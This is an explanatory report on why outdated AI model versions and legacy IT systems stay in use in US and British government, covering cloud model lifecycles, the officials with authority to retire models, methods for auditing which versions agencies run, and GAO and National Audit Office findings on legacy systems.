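# Outdated AI models in government: why they stay in use and how oversight can retire them

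## What an outdated model is and who can take it out of service

Government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) models to answer questions from the public, sort claims, analyze aerial photographs and draft documents. They often buy these models from private companies, which release new ones faster than governments buy software. An agency can therefore end up running a model that its maker has already replaced. US federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Senior leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) told GAO that an ordinary federal contract can take two years to award. Some models leave the market sooner than that. Retiring an old model can be easy or nearly impossible, depending on where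 it runs and who has authority over it.

### Versions and their stages

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the current US federal rules in two memoranda dated 3 April 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) covers how agencies use AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22) covers how they buy it.

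In M-25-21, OMB defines an AI model as the part of an information system that produces outputs from inputs by computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques. A model's weights are the numerical parameters that help determine those outputs. Further training changes the weights and can change the answers, even if the brand name stays the same. A *model version* is one fixed release, identified by a name and a date or number, such as OpenAI's gpt-4o 2024-11-20. Staff would probably have called both the May 2024 and November 2024 versions "GPT-4o", but Microsoft retired the May version from Azure Government, its cloud for US government customers, on 31 March 2026 and scheduled the November version to last until 1 October.

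An *outdated model* is a version that its maker has replaced with a newer one and that somebody still uses. Cloud providers have their own labels for this part of a model's life, and Microsoft puts every version in Azure Government into one of four stages:

- Generally available: any customer can deploy the version. Its weights are fixed, and security patches do not affect its outputs.
- Legacy: newer, more capable models exist, and customers should plan to move. They can still start new deployments.
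- Deprecated: new customers cannot get the version. Existing customers can keep running it and can even create more deployments of it.
- Retired: the version is out of service, and every request to it returns the error "410 Gone".

These labels are a poor guide to whether a model is outdated. The legacy stage is optional, so a version can go straight from generally available to deprecated. In the June 2026 government schedule, Microsoft still listed gpt-4o 2024-11-20 as generally available, although the same row named gpt-4.1 as its replacement, so an auditor who searched only for "deprecated" would have missed it.

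Retirement can also go unnoticed because the agency's tool still works. For some types of deployment, Microsoft automatically moves customers to the replacement if the same type is available in the same region, so an agency may end up using a model that nobody there has tested. Customers who reserve capacity, in what Microsoft calls provisioned deployments, must make the move themselves. To give customers time to test, Microsoft commits to an *overlap period* in which both the old and new versions are available, though in the government cloud it may last only about 30 days.

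A *legacy system* is old government software or hardware that is obsolete or hard to support but still in use. It is distinct from an outdated model, since legacy systems and modern apps can each use either a new model or an outdated one.

### Outdated and flawed are different problems

A model version becomes outdated when its maker releases a newer one. Its weights don't change, so if it did a narrow job well last year, it may well do so this year. Officials at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, told GAO that they run leading models through a range of tests, partly to learn whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. OMB encourages agencies to make vendors return to an earlier version when a new one misses performance standards. An agency with good test results for an outdated model has a reasonable case for waiting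 to replace it.

A model can be faulty without being outdated. In its coverage of the 2024 federal AI inventories, Gizmodo recalled a racially biased model that the US tax agency used to choose taxpayers for audit and a VA suicide-prevention algorithm that put white men ahead of other groups. Neither complaint was about the model's age. At the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), officials found that a model for assessing storm and disaster damage did not reliably distinguish types of dwelling. According to GAO, FEMA still chose to keep the vendor for another 12 months, but by February 2026 officials reported that the tool was no longer in use.

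Agencies also drop models that are neither outdated nor demonstrably harmful. In January 2023, VA dropped SoKat, a tool that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts, because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify its cost.

The case for retiring a model is strongest when tests show a serious flaw, the maker offers a successor without it, and the agency keeps using the old version anyway. Showing only that a model is old, or that it has a flaw its successor shares, does not establish that case.

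### From the model's maker to its user

Suppose a federal benefits agency has a chatbot that answers claimants' questions about eligibility. OpenAI makes the model version it uses, and Microsoft runs that version on servers in Azure Government. A contractor built the web page, wrote the model's standing instructions, and linked the chatbot to the agency's handbook. The agency's benefits office pays the contractor, and claimants read the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

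Some chains don't include Microsoft, because OpenAI also sells to agencies directly and through a reseller, Carahsoft. The length of the chain affects who learns that a model is about to be retired. Microsoft sends its retirement notices to the owners of subscriptions with active deployments. If the contractor owns the subscription, the notice goes to the contractor, and the benefits office may learn of it only if the contractor passes it on.

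The same chatbot could rest on a model that the agency holds in any of four ways.

| Way of holding | Where the model runs | Who can switch it off | Can it outlast its maker's support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | On the vendor's or cloud provider's servers | The provider, for every customer; the agency, for itself | Only as long as the provider keeps it running |
| Self-hosted | On machines that the agency controls, from files it holds | The agency alone | Yes, with no fixed limit |
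| Embedded | Inside another product or a contractor's service | The product's vendor or the contractor; the agency, by turning off the feature or dropping the product | Yes, if the vendor or contractor holds the files |
| Custom-trained | On the agency's or the developer's machines | Whoever runs it, within the terms of the contract | Yes, if the agency has the files and the right to use them |

A *hosted model* is the easiest kind to retire because it has an end date that the agency does not choose. That date can be later for government than for commercial customers. Microsoft's June 2026 schedules had gpt-4.1 leaving the commercial cloud in October 2026 and the government cloud in October 2027. A host may also keep serving a model after its maker drops it from its own app, as Microsoft did with versions of GPT-4o after OpenAI removed it from the ChatGPT app in February 2026. A purchase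 agreement can also last longer than a model version. GSA announced a government-wide deal for ChatGPT models that was due to run for 27 months from October 2026, whereas Microsoft normally retires a version 18 months after its commercial launch.

Nothing forces an agency to retire a *self-hosted model*. The agency has the weights as files, which do not wear out and which the maker cannot take back. If the benefits agency had built its chatbot this way, the chatbot could still be using a 2024 model in 2034, provided somebody maintained the hardware.

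An *embedded model* is the hardest to see. GSA bought software to track building maintenance, and officials told GAO that the vendor added a chatbot GSA had not required. An official quoted by Gizmodo said of proprietary vendors that "a lot of the time we don't know what they're doing". Some embedded models fall outside the purchasing rules because OMB exempts common commercial products that contain AI, such as word processors, and AI that a contractor itself chooses to use.

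A *custom-trained model* is one that an agency or its contractor trained for a particular job. It may age without ever becoming outdated in the strict sense, because no maker is working on a successor. OMB tells agencies to share custom-developed models and their weights with one another, with exceptions for matters such as security and contractual limits, so an agency that retires its own copy may leave others running elsewhere in government.

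### Who can act

A vendor can retire a hosted model for all its customers at once, even for reasons unrelated to any particular customer. It cannot retire a model whose files an agency already holds. It also does not have to retire a model because one agency's tests went badly, unless the contract requires it.

The **contracting officer** signs, changes and ends contracts on the government's behalf. For the benefits chatbot, the contracting officer could let the contract lapse instead of using an option to renew it. Until then, what the officer can demand depends on the contract's terms. FEMA officials who used an existing contract to get an AI planning tool quickly told GAO that its terms did not let them require the vendor to test the tool after the award. M-25-22 applies to contracts from solicitations issued after September 2025 and to older contracts renewed after that, so a renewal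 is also a chance to add retirement terms.

Every agency under M-25-21 must have a **chief AI officer**, whose strongest powers concern *high-impact AI*, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must stop a high-impact use that lacks the required safeguards. The chief AI officer can exempt a use from one or more of these safeguards through a written and recorded *waiver*, and can revoke the waiver at any time.

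Much depends on whether an AI use is labeled high-impact. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human-resources agency, advised other agencies that AI for evaluating job applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the evidence and adopts the result, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OPM reasoned that the official's review then justifies the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a tool can significantly affect an outcome and still not be subject to the safeguards. Both arguments have merit, since a reviewer may examine the file or merely approve the summary. OMB allows a use to be found high-impact with or without human oversight, and a chief AI officer who doubts the review can overturn a finding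 that a use is not high-impact. The benefits chatbot might avoid the label if it only explains the rules, but would be much less likely to if its output settled claims.

The wording of the test is also inconsistent. OMB wrote "a principal basis" in M-25-21 and "the primary basis" in a footnote to M-25-22, even though the footnote cites M-25-21 for the meaning. A decision can have several principal bases but only one primary basis, so a contracting officer who relies on the footnote could miss a use that the chief AI officer would catch.

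**The authorizing official.** A federal information system needs an *authorization to operate* before it may run. The Federal Privacy Council defines this as a senior official's decision to let the system operate and to accept the risk explicitly. The same official can withdraw the authorization. The risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, treats withdrawal as a special case of denial, and all activity halts when an official denies authorization to a system already in operation. This is probably the bluntest tool available inside an agency. But authorization exists to control security and privacy risks, so a chatbot that gives claimants wrong answers over a secure connection may not lose it. NIST does count a breach of federal or agency policy as a ground for withdrawal, so an agency that writes end dates for model versions into its policy gives the official a reason to act.

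The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) gives agencies a standard, reusable security assessment of cloud services (GSA, 2025). Its approvals apply to a whole service rather than to a particular model. When FedRAMP (2025) gave priority to AI tools, the first entry on its list was ChatGPT Enterprise, a product whose underlying models change. Each agency still decides for itself whether to use a service, and FedRAMP counts the resulting authorization letters in its public marketplace. NIST does not require these authorizations to have an end date, but it lets agencies name events that trigger a review, and the replacement of a model version could be one of them.

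**The inspector general** is the independent watchdog within a US agency. Inspectors general can audit the chatbot, read the agency's records and subpoena documents from the contractor. A subpoena may be the only way to learn which version an embedded model is. Inspectors general report to the agency head and to Congress, but they cannot run the agency's programmes, so they cannot order the model shut off.

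National audit offices, such as GAO in the United States and the National Audit Office in Britain, examine agencies from outside. They too can recommend changes but not order them. In April 2026 GAO recommended that four agencies require staff to record lessons from AI purchases, and all four agreed. GAO had found that VA kept no such lessons from SoKat.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a national data protection regulator can limit or ban the processing of personal data, and Britain's Information Commissioner can issue enforcement notices. An order of either kind stops a model that needs personal data to do its job, whoever holds the files, but does not affect a model that works without personal data. The United States has no equivalent regulator over federal agencies. The closest is the senior agency official for privacy, whom the agency's own head designates, according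 to the Federal Privacy Council.

Congress can forbid a use of AI, attach conditions to funding, or require agencies to disclose what they run, as it did when it made AI inventories a legal duty. It also created one of the gaps in the current rules through the Advancing American AI Act, which exempts common commercial products with AI inside them. OMB quotes that exemption in M-25-22. OMB cites no statute for the exemption that covers a contractor's own choice of AI, so a new memorandum could probably remove it.

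## Finding out which model versions are in use

No public federal list shows which model versions agencies run, so an auditor has to build one. The auditor starts with the inventory of AI uses that each agency publishes, then adds the uses the agency left out, the models inside contractors' products and the versions running in the agency's cloud accounts. Each source has gaps, and many of them show up only when the auditor compares the lists.

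### The public inventory

Congress requires most agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), each agency posts its inventory on its website, at an address ending in "/ai". OMB also publishes a merged list. The latest, for 2025, has about 3,600 uses, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Agencies had retired about 325 of them, roughly 9%.

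Both figures count "use cases", meaning specific scenarios in which an agency uses AI, rather than model versions. If a benefits agency gave its chatbot a newer model, the entry would still read "deployed". An entry becomes "retired" only when the agency ends the use or abandons its development, and the agency has to list it that way only once before dropping it. The 9% is therefore closer to one year's retirements than to a running total. The number of uses can also grow because agencies change what they report. NASA's count went from 18 to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had begun to report research projects it had previously left out.

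For 2025, OMB listed 23 general fields, plus nine on risk management for deployed high-impact uses. None of them covers the model's name, its version, its release date or the vendor's end date. The closest fields are the date the use began, the vendor's name and the name of any system whose authorization to operate covers the use. The start date is weak evidence of the version. A chatbot that opened in February 2025 cannot have started on a model released later, but someone may have changed the model since. OMB also stopped asking for contract numbers, according to FedManager's *OMB Issuing Updated Guidance on AI Use Cases*. Without them, it is harder to trace an entry to the contractor who knows the version.

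The inventories are more useful for finding a vendor than a version. When President Trump ordered agencies in early 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* used them to trace the company's Claude models to the Commerce Department, Idaho National Laboratory and Customs and Border Protection. Commerce was using "Claude for Government", a product name that does not identify a version.

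Everyday office tools are harder to trace. OMB lets agencies report 20 kinds of common commercial use collectively, including drafting documents, summarizing reports and writing code, unless a use is high-impact. Many staff chatbots probably fall under this rule. An OMB official said more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, FedScoop reported. The Energy Department says its collective list includes estimated license counts by category. Those counts show how many people a bad model could affect, but they don't identify which model those people are using.

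Auditors should save a dated copy of every file they use, because agencies sometimes revise their published inventories. The Environmental Protection Agency first released its 2025 inventory on 10 February 2026, but the copies on its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* page (2026) are dated April and May. FedScoop found that several agencies changed their entries around the April deadline for high-impact safeguards, and that some removed the high-impact label.

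### Uses missing from the public file

Public inventories may list only a small part of an agency's AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), counted 126 active uses in the agency's internal inventory as of June 2025. The IRS had marked 65 of these as sensitive, exempt research, or both. Of the 61 it could publish, only 25 appeared as individual entries in the January 2026 inventory of its parent department, the Treasury. IRS officials said that Treasury had held some back and that the staff responsible for the uses had asked to withhold others.

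An auditor should ask for the agency's internal inventory, or at least its full submission to OMB, which includes uses withheld from the public. OMB's rules let an agency withhold a use only if publishing it would conflict with law or government-wide policy. It may not do so to avoid embarrassment or hide inefficiency, so the auditor can ask which law or policy justifies withholding each use.

Some uses appear in neither version. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and so are AI in national security systems and most basic and applied research. Brookings, a think tank, reports in *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) that the inventories also do not account for AI that the Department of Government Efficiency tried to deploy. Only someone with a right to the agency's records, such as an inspector general, is likely to find these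 uses.

Other uses are missing because nobody reported them. The Small Business Administration (SBA) published its first inventory in March 2026, although the first federal requirement dates from 2020. A second GAO report, also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that officials could not explain the gap, citing staff turnover and a lack of records. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the SBA's inspector general then found that the inventory omitted a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact, but SBA managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The missing pilot was probably covered by a $300,000 contract with the software company Palantir, listed in contracting documents as "SBA Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp". If so, a search of those documents would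 have found it.

### Models inside contractors' products

About 80% of the IRS's AI uses involved some contracting. Across government, most entries omit how the agency obtained its AI, but among those that include it, Brookings found contractors involved in 72% of fully deployed uses. A photo caption in the Brookings report cites press accounts that the Pentagon used Claude through a contract with Palantir. If a record of such a use named only the vendor, readers could not learn the model's maker or version from it.

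Agency staff may not know that a product contains AI. The IRS pays ID.me to verify taxpayers' identities, and IRS officials told GAO they had not known that the service used AI. The agency's criminal investigators also used several contracted AI tools to gather online information but had listed none of them in the inventory. The investigators blamed unclear rules from 2024 and said that listing the tools might have revealed sensitive details to people outside law enforcement. GAO said the IRS could describe such tools in general terms in the main inventory and keep a separate, detailed one for investigators.

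Searching the text of contracts is a practical start. IRS purchasing staff warned that a contract may not mention AI, because contracts usually describe the result the agency wants rather than the technology, but an official who had tried keyword searches thought they were feasible. GAO advised purchasing staff to work out the search terms with the IRS's AI governance team, and noted that the IRS already had software to search the full text of its contracts. When GAO asked, the IRS still had thousands of contracting documents to examine.

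The auditor can then write to each likely contractor and ask:

- which models the product uses, by maker and version
- where each model runs, and who owns the cloud account
- who receives the provider's retirement notices
- whether the version can change without the agency's agreement.

### Versions running in the cloud

For hosted models, the cloud account is better evidence than what people remember, because the provider uses the same settings to run the model. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, this takes two queries. The first lists the account's deployments and their settings. In an example published by Microsoft, these include the model (gpt-35-turbo), its version (0613) and an upgrade rule, "OnceCurrentVersionExpired", under which Azure moves the deployment to another version when the current one expires. The second query returns the lifecycle status and end date of each model in a region,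 according to Microsoft. Matching the two results by name and version shows which models the agency is running and how long until each reaches its end date.

The auditor needs both the status and the date, because a model labeled "generally available" can already have an end date, as in one of Microsoft's sample results.

Each query covers one account or region, so the auditor must repeat it for every account and region. Contractors have to run the queries on their own accounts and hand over the output. For a self-hosted model, somebody must read the version from the files on the agency's machines. The list also needs regular updates, since Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model on short notice if it finds a security or compliance problem.

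### Comparing the lists

Other auditors could copy a comparison in *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), by the Department of Agriculture's inspector general. Inspectors checked whether each of the 82 operational AI uses in the department's 2024 inventory also appeared in its security tracking system. Of these, 73 were missing from the system and had gone into use without an authorization to operate. Two of the other nine lacked required documents in the system. The inspectors also could not verify that the list of 82 was complete, because the department relied on staff to report their own uses once a year. The department had still met OMB's requirement to publish an inventory, so meeting that requirement is little evidence that the inventory is accurate.

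Cloud and contract records can be compared with the inventory in the same way. A deployment with no inventory entry is probably an unreported use or a forgotten test. An entry with no matching deployment may be a use that has ended, or one that runs on a contractor's account. If a contract involves AI but matches neither an inventory entry nor a deployment, the product may have a model embedded in it.

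Errors within entries make the matching harder. At the IRS, GAO found at least one problem in each of 62 entries. Nearly 10% of entries did not give the use's status or stage, so a reader could not tell whether the AI was running. One entry covered three different uses of a model for choosing tax returns to audit, and another combined two separate coding tools. IRS officials defended the audit entry by saying that all three uses had a similar goal, and the coding entry by saying that the agency's definition allows one use case to contain several models. Separate entries, which GAO prefers, work better for finding outdated models because each tool may use a different model version.

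Late reporting may matter even more. An IRS project to spot insider threats began in November 2022 but did not appear in the inventory until June 2025, 31 months later. Microsoft usually keeps a model version available for 18 months, so a hosted version could be released and retired before the agency listed the use. The IRS had also become less able to fix such problems, because its AI governance team lost more than three quarters of its staff in 2025 and suspended its quality reviews.

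The IRS is not unusual. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found incomplete or inaccurate data in the fiscal year 2022 inventories of 15 of the 20 agencies that listed any uses. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a later review of 11 agencies, found the data reliable enough for a general overview of the number and types of uses, but tracking versions takes much more detail. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories lacked some of the risk information that OMB requires.

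### A record that would reveal an outdated model

The record below is for the benefits chatbot described earlier. The agency, its contractor and the test dates are invented. The model details match Microsoft's June 2026 schedule for Azure Government, and the replacement's version date comes from Microsoft's commercial schedule.

| Field | Example entry | In OMB's 2025 template? |
|---|---|---|
| Use case ID | BEN-0042 | Yes, but agencies may omit it from the public file |
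| Purpose and stage | Answers claimants' eligibility questions; deployed | Yes |
| Start date | 3 February 2025 | Yes |
| High-impact? | No | Yes |
| Authorization to operate | Yes, under "Claims Portal" | Yes |
| Companies involved | Contractor: Example Web Services; host: Microsoft; model maker: OpenAI | Vendor only |
| Contract number and renewal date | EX-1234; 30 September 2026 | No |
| Model and version | gpt-4o 2024-11-20 | No |
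| Location and account owner | Azure Government; contractor's account | No |
| Lifecycle status | Generally available | No |
| Vendor's end date | 1 October 2026 | No |
| Replacement and its end date | gpt-4.1 2025-04-14; October 2027 | No |
| Upgrade rule | Automatic when the current version expires | No |
| Latest tests | Current version: January 2025; replacement: none | Only whether testing took place before deployment, for deployed high-impact uses |
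| Date and method of check | 15 June 2026; cloud query | No |

The lifecycle status alone would not reveal a problem, but the other fields show that the replacement is already 14 months old, the current version has 15 weeks left, and Azure may then switch claimants to a model the agency has not tested. They also show that the contract comes up for renewal the day before the model's end date, so the agency can put retirement terms into the new contract. Moving to gpt-4.1 would give the agency only about one more year.

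If a use case relies on several models, each needs its own record.

### Signs that a list is incomplete

An auditor with only a few days can look for these signs:

- **Entries disappear without a retirement.** An ended use should appear once as retired. Checking this is difficult without stable IDs. Brookings, matching by agency and name, could link just over 1,000 uses between the 2024 and 2025 inventories, about half of the 2024 list.
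- **Whole units are absent.** Fraud and criminal investigation teams are worth checking first, given what auditors found at the IRS and the SBA.
- **New entries appear only around the annual request for data.** This suggests that nobody updates the list during the year.
- **The waiver count is too high.** Agencies must publish the number of uses with waived safeguards, even when they withhold the uses themselves. If that number is larger than the number of waived uses the public can see, the agency is withholding some high-impact AI.
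- **Well-known suppliers are missing.** If the agency has a contract with an AI company that no entry names, the auditor should ask what the contract pays for.

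## Why old government software stays in service: what the audits found

An auditor can learn from an accurate list which old model versions an agency runs, but not why it keeps them. Auditors have spent much longer studying why agencies keep legacy systems, such as tax databases and air traffic control systems. Many of the same agencies now run AI models, under the same budget rules and often with the same planning habits.

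### Three replacements in six years

In June 2019, GAO analyzed 65 federal legacy systems and picked the ten that most needed modernizing. They cost about $337 million a year to run, and the oldest was about 51 years old, according to *Agencies Need to Continue Addressing Critical Legacy Systems* (2023), GAO director Kevin Walsh's testimony to a House subcommittee.

By February 2025, agencies had modernized three of the ten systems, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers federal technology. The three systems were at the SBA, OPM and the Defense Department, according to FedScoop's *The GAO flagged 10 ‘critical’ legacy IT systems* (2025). Agencies expected to finish four more within a few years and two in five years or more. The Department of Homeland Security had no date for the last one.

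Even the dates agencies do give can slip by years. In April 2022 the Transportation Department told GAO that its new system would go live that fall. By 2025 the department was aiming for 2026.

GAO published a second list in July 2025. It asked major departments to name their three most outdated systems, compiled a list of 69, and chose 11 as the highest priority, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems*. Eight of the 11 used outdated programming languages, seven had known security vulnerabilities, and four had hardware or software that its makers no longer supported. The Environmental Protection Agency's system relied on obsolete hardware with vulnerabilities that the agency could not fix without modernizing the system. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had a system on both lists and did not expect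 to finish modernizing it until about 2035, 16 years after GAO first listed it.

| | 2019 list | 2025 list |
|---|---|---|
| Systems GAO considered | 65 | 69 |
| Systems it chose | 10 | 11 |
| Age of chosen systems | About 8 to 51 years | 23 to 60 years |
| Had a complete modernization plan | 2 | 3 |
| Had an incomplete plan or none | 8 | 8 |

GAO was looking for the worst cases, so three in ten is not the rate at which the government replaces old software in general. GAO also relied on departments to nominate systems for the 2025 list, and it thinks more systems probably need attention. It withheld the systems' names to avoid giving attackers a list of targets, which makes it hard for outsiders to follow progress.

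### Most of the money goes to what already runs

The federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT. About 80% of that reportedly goes to operating and maintaining existing systems, according to GAO's *Critical Actions Needed to Urgently Address IT Acquisition and Management Challenges* (2025). The 80% includes modern systems, so it doesn't measure what old technology costs. But replacements for old systems have to compete with every other new project for the remaining fifth or so of the budget.

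The IRS's Business Master File, which holds business tax records and dates from 1965, shows why agencies tend to keep old systems. The National Taxpayers Union reports that it costs $332 million a year to run. The IRS first estimated in 2024 that modernizing it would cost $549 million, but an independent assessment that April put the figure at $1.25 billion. Even if the new system cost nothing to run, the IRS would need between 20 months and almost four years of savings to recover the cost. It would also have to keep paying for the old system until the new one was ready. Managers with annual budgets face the cost well before they see any savings.

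VA told GAO that, for some systems, modernization may cost more than maintenance over the system's life. That comparison can be unreliable because agencies' figures for their old systems can be incomplete. The IRS's standard method of accounting for IT costs, which OMB requires, did not capture the true cost of running legacy systems, according to Nextgov's *IRS not capturing the true cost of its legacy IT footprint* (2023). The IRS planned to use a new tool to get more detail.

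Delays in replacing old software also cost money. The Education Department fell behind on a programme to modernize student aid and had to keep an old system longer than planned. GAO estimated the extra cost at $26.5 million or more.

Extra money doesn't always speed up modernization, because an agency that can't award contracts or hire staff will still be slow to replace old systems. In 2022 Congress gave the IRS about $4.8 billion to modernize its systems. In fiscal year 2024 the agency spent about $1.5 billion on its 23 modernization programmes, $512 million less than planned, according to GAO's *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025). Sixteen programmes underspent by between 12% and 60%. Some of the work cost less than expected, but the IRS often blamed late contracts and unfilled jobs. Late contracts left the Business Master File programme with $21 million unspent. The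 IRS said the underspending had not harmed the overall schedule, and it delivered 181 of 190 projects on time that year.

### The people who know the system leave

Many of these systems run on COBOL, a programming language introduced in 1959, or on assembly language, which is specific to one type of machine. Fewer people learn either one now. GAO reported in 2016 that the Social Security Administration had to rehire retired employees to maintain its COBOL systems. Other agencies may have to pay extra for specialists or contractors.

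An agency needs specialists who know an old system both to run it and to explain it to the people building the new one. In 2018 GAO found that the IRS was short of staff who knew its old programming languages. The shortage put tax processing at risk and slowed the replacement of the core system. When OPM was replacing its old trust fund accounting system, it extended two milestones by a year, partly because its staff did not know the old software well enough. Each specialist who leaves can therefore make a system riskier to keep and harder to replace. The IRS has recently lost 23% of its IT workforce, according to the National Taxpayers Union.

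Hardware has a similar problem. Some manufacturers have gone out of business, leaving agencies with no source of spare parts, Walsh said on a GAO podcast, *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025).

### The service cannot stop

In June 2015 a hardware failure in the State Department's old consular systems halted visa processing for 13 days and left a backlog of 650,000 visas. The outage is a good reason to replace old systems, but it also shows why officials hesitate, since a botched replacement could stop the same service.

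The risk is greater when other systems depend on the old one. Almost all the IRS's applications rely, directly or indirectly, on the Individual Master File, which holds individual taxpayers' accounts and is more than 60 years old. The IRS began its current attempt to replace the file in 2009 and had spent $2 billion on it by September 2024. One major milestone slipped from 2014 to 2023, and the IRS was then aiming to finish the replacement in fiscal year 2028.

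Agencies weigh a system's importance when they decide what to modernize. HHS considers how many of its own and other agencies' core functions depend on the system. Greater dependence should give a system higher priority, but it also makes modernizing it riskier. Agencies also consider performance. The Transportation Department told GAO that a legacy system should be modernized when it no longer works properly. Under a test like that, a system that still works may have to wait, even if almost nobody left in the agency understands it.

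Partial fixes also make it easier to put off replacing old systems. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, moved computers with unsupported operating systems onto isolated networks or disconnected them entirely. This protects them from remote attack, although GAO has warned that someone could still reach an isolated system through a USB device.

Old systems also stay in service when agencies change their priorities. By January 2023 the IRS had suspended six modernization programmes, including two essential to replacing the Individual Master File, and had moved staff to other work. Three months later it said additional funding would let it finish by 2028. In March 2025 it told GAO it had paused its modernization programmes altogether.

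### Plans that leave out the shutdown

GAO expects a modernization plan to include milestones, a description of the work, and details of what will happen to the old system. Agencies often leave out at least one of these. Nine of the 11 systems on the 2025 list had plans, but only the plans for the Homeland Security, Interior and Environmental Protection Agency systems included all three. The Defense and Energy systems had no plans.

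An agency without a plan for its old system may finish the new one and still be unable to turn the old one off. Walsh said on the podcast that "the last thing we want is a new system and an old system," because the agency then has to maintain both.

GAO's review of the IRS's 23 modernization programmes, as of September 2024, showed that the shutdown was the weakest part of the plans.

| Element of the plan | Fully covered | Partly covered | Not covered | No old system to retire |
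|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milestones | 20 | 3 | 0 | – |
| Description of the work | 20 | 3 | 0 | – |
| Disposal of the old system | 10 | 3 | 2 | 8 |

Fifteen programmes had an old system to retire, and five of them had a gap in their plans for doing so. Another eight had nothing to retire, including one that had already shut its old systems down. The two plans that did not cover disposal at all were for user authentication and live taxpayer assistance.

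A partial plan may describe the shutdown in detail without giving a date. The National Taxpayers Union identified one of the systems on GAO's 2025 list, from its description, as the Integrated Data Retrieval System, which IRS employees use to look up and change taxpayers' accounts. In January 2022 the IRS wrote a retirement strategy for modernizing and decommissioning the system's components over nine releases. The strategy gave no dates or durations for the releases, so nobody could tell whether the work was late.

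The IRS has improved. In January 2023, GAO reported in *IRS Needs to Complete Modernization Plans and Fully Address Cloud Computing Requirements* that six of the agency's nine programmes to replace old systems had no plan for disposing of those systems. Officials said they would deal with disposal "at the appropriate time".

However, a better plan doesn't guarantee that the old system will be shut down. GAO gave the Individual Master File programme full marks on all three elements, but the file is still in use. After the March 2025 pause, the IRS drafted nine new initiatives to pursue instead of the 23 programmes, so even the complete plans may lapse. OPM, by contrast, finished modernizing its system from the 2019 list, even though it still hadn't shown GAO a comprehensive plan in May 2023. An auditor should check the old system itself as well as the plan.

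OMB could have required agencies to make better plans for replacing old systems. GAO recommended in 2016 that OMB direct agencies to identify the systems that most needed replacing. OMB agreed and drafted guidance but never issued it, and in 2025 GAO asked Congress to require such plans instead.

### Britain's count of old systems

British departments reported at least 228 legacy systems in March 2024, according to the National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025). They rated 63 of these red, meaning that operational and security problems were both likely and serious. Departments had no fully funded plan to fix the problems in 120 of the 228 systems (53%). The government also left legacy systems out of its new scheme for independent security reviews because many of the recommended controls would not apply to them.

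The worst systems were more likely to get funding. The government later counted 72 red-rated systems, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that 21 of them (29%) had no funding for the work they needed, Computer Weekly reported.

In its 2021 spending review, the British government allocated £1.3 billion to departments for cyber security and legacy IT. From January 2023, some departments made large cuts to their cyber security programmes to fund other priorities. The Treasury and the Government Digital Service now monitor departments' spending and can step in if money for legacy IT is being spent on something else, according to PublicTechnology's *GDS and Treasury monitor departments to prevent diversion of funding* (2025).

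Some critics trace the problem to how governments classify the spending. The think tank Re:State argues that government too often treats digital work as the cost of a single programme (Think Digital Partners, *Public sector reform will stall without legacy IT overhaul*, 2026). The money can then run out when the project ends, while the software still needs upkeep. A technology leader told an official advisory council that "building technology services is not the same as building bridges" and that such services need money for running costs rather than capital (Civil Service World, *Legacy tech*). Computer Weekly reported that a 2025 review found the government favored new programmes over maintaining old systems. The review also found that legacy systems cost three to four times as much to maintain as modern alternatives.

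By January 2025 the count had risen to 319 systems across 28 organizations, with about a quarter rated red, according to Civil Service World's *Departments have underestimated threat posed by cyberattacks, MPs warn*. Departments assess themselves, so the count may have risen because they found or reported more of the systems they already had.

Nobody can say how many of those systems are gone. The technology department suspended the reporting scheme in 2025 because of the burden on departments. In April 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that there was no comprehensive record of which systems departments had fixed or decommissioned, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), a copy of the official answer. She said a legacy action plan with targets would follow later in the year. By October the government had abolished the technology department. The government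 promised an action plan by the end of 2026 for setting up a modernization taskforce, according to UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026). It also said its financial systems could not produce annual figures for digital spending across departments. A central list of old AI models could lapse as the reporting scheme did.

### Which causes apply to AI models

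The youngest system on GAO's 2025 list was 23 years old, so none of this evidence comes from modern AI. Some of the causes should still apply to AI models.

The budget problem also applies to AI models, though usually on a smaller scale. The benefits agency has already budgeted for its chatbot contract, but testing a successor takes staff time and may require a contract change. Moving to a new hosted version may need little new software, so cost should be less of an obstacle to replacing a chatbot than to replacing a tax database. It could be a much bigger obstacle if the agency has to retrain a custom model, or if the successor to a self-hosted model needs new hardware.

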